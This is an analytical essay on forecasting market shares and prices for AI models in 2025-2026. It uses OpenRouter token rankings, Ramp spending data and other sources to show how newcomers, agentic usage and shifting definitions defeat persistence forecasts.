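A persistence forecast made in April 2025 would have assigned 53 percentage points of the market to the wrong developers. Five developers that started at zero (the four in the table and Nvidia, which later had 0.3%) accounted for 34 of those points. No reweighting of the old shares could have given these five a share above zero. A zero here may only mean that a developer was outside the weekly top nine, so some of the five may already have had small sales. Including those small shares would not have improved the forecast much.

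Reserving part of the market for newcomers would have reduced the error, even with a poor guess at their share. If the forecaster had reserved 20% for them and scaled down everyone else, she would have misplaced 35 points. If she had reserved a third, the share newcomers actually took, she would have misplaced 24. The remaining error comes mostly from Google's decline and Qwen's rise, which a forecast of the newcomers' total doesn't capture. But in a year without newcomers, a 20% reserve misplaces 20 points.

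DeepSeek, an existing developer, gained the most after April, although its share had halved over the previous year. In the week to 7 December 2026, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* listed two DeepSeek models with a combined 91 trillion tokens, equal to roughly 36% of the 250 trillion tokens OpenRouter handled in the last full week of November. A forecaster who had concluded from the first year that only newcomers matter would have missed DeepSeek's gain.

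New models can also lose customers quickly. Tencent's Hy4 flash had no tokens in the previous thirty days and ranked third in the latest thirty, then its token volume fell by 65% in a week. A forecast using fast exponential weighting would have risen and fallen with it.

The share of open-weight models is a simpler example of the same point. A persistence forecast from the first week of December 2025 would have given 31% for a year later, and the long-run average would have given about 25%. The outcome was 78%, so both methods missed by around fifty points, while their forecasts differed by only six.

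### Agents as a new kind of product

A new type of product can change what customers buy as well as who sells it. An AI agent works through a task in many steps, sending its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at each step. OpenRouter classifies each API key, the code that identifies a customer's software, by seven signals, such as how often the software uses tools and how quickly its requests follow one another. Agent-like keys sent 19% of tokens in December 2025, overtook human-like keys in the week of 2 February, and sent 79% in November 2026.

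In October the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person. In November agents made 21% of requests. If all other requests had been as long as a person's, the average request would have contained about 21,000 tokens. A forecaster who predicted the number of requests perfectly, but assumed every request was as long as a person's, would have underestimated total tokens about sixfold.

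In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026), working with Kharazian, found that businesses' token use follows the same weekly pattern as their other card spending and drops sharply at weekends. Agents working around the clock would not be expected to produce this pattern. The finding is compatible with OpenRouter's, despite appearing to contradict it, because the two define an agent's work differently. If an engineer starts a coding agent on Tuesday morning and watches it work, OpenRouter may classify the key as agentic, while the tokens still appear on a weekday in Ramp's data.

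Ramp's figures by department show how much the market came to depend on coding agents. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could classify in October, which Kharazian attributes to these tools. Customer service and support teams' share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, possibly because of chatbots that answer customers, which may be the market's next major product. A forecaster in June had past spending data for those teams, unlike for seller D, but their 0.8% share gave no sign of a sixteenfold rise.

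### How the definition of the market changes the leader

In December 2025, OpenAI or Anthropic could have been the leader depending on what one counted.

| What the share measures | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses on Ramp that paid each company | 36.8% | 16.7% |
| The two companies' sales to first-time buyers on Ramp | 60% | 40% |
| Enterprise spending on models, from Menlo Ventures | 27% | 40% |

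Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result. Axios also notes that Menlo's figures covered only use through APIs, the interfaces that let other software call a model, and left out chatbot subscriptions. Leaving those out would favour Anthropic even if Menlo had no stake, because ChatGPT leads among consumers. Ramp has no such stake, but its customers are more likely than most businesses to adopt new technology early, and its data miss employees who use free tools.

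Tokens and dollars give different rankings too. In April 2026 Google had 13.3% of OpenRouter's tokens and Anthropic had 12.3%, but Codesota estimated that Anthropic had 46.3% of the spending and Google 7.0%. Codesota priced every past week at current rates, so a backtest on its dollar series would use prices that nobody knew at the time. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Google passed Anthropic in spending on 30 November, but one day on one platform is weak evidence of a lasting change.

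OpenAI's share of its combined revenue with Anthropic fell from about two-thirds at the start of 2026 to roughly 40% by August, judging from figures Epoch AI collected. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* describes a market in which these two companies earn almost all the revenue, but it counts only start-ups and so excludes Google's sales.

Use of open-weight models has risen greatly on OpenRouter, but the rise is hard to find elsewhere. In Ramp's August data, only 6.4% of businesses that paid for AI used the routing services through which Ramp tracks open models. Developers who choose a routing service presumably want to switch models easily, so market shares on these services probably change faster than among businesses that buy directly. Even on OpenRouter, closed models received nearly three-quarters of spending.

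Adoption figures have the same problem. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's September figure of 55.9% of businesses with a McKinsey survey from May and June in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use. McKinsey asked people in 97 countries about their organisations, 36% of which had revenue above $1 billion, while Ramp counted businesses that paid for AI that month. A forecaster who put the two numbers in one series would wrongly conclude that adoption fell sharply over the summer. For the same reason, a forecast of market share should name the unit, the sample and the publisher whose figure will settle it.

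### Average prices and prices for a fixed capability

OpenRouter's average price per million paid tokens fell by 84% between early January and late November 2026, from $0.88 to $0.14, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of OpenRouter's findings. The summary attributes 33% of the fall to reuse of text that the model had already processed, which costs less, and 28% to the move to open-weight models. A larger proportion of input tokens, which are cheaper than output tokens, contributed 16%. New models that launched at lower prices contributed only about 3%.

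Most of the decline therefore came from changes in what customers bought. For example, suppose closed models always cost $1.00 per million tokens and open-weight ones always cost $0.10. If the open-weight share rises from 31% to 78%, the average price falls 59%, from $0.72 to $0.30, even though no seller has changed a price. Extrapolating that decline would be a mistake, because the open-weight share can't rise above 100%, so the average can't fall below $0.10.

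The average price Ramp's customers paid fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 by about September. This average also mixes price cuts with changes in use, and it is probably higher because Ramp's customers use expensive models more heavily. Neither series measures how the price of a given capability changed.

To measure the price of a given level of capability, a forecaster picks a test score and records the price of the cheapest model that reaches it each month. This price stays flat until a cheaper model arrives, then drops at once. If it halves every four months on average, persistence (forecasting no change) is right about three times out of four one month ahead, but its forecasts a year ahead are too high by a factor of eight. Using the average rate of decline corrects for this as long as cheaper models keep arriving at the same pace. The forecaster can't determine from past prices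 whether they will, and the model that sets next year's price may come from a company that isn't selling one yet.
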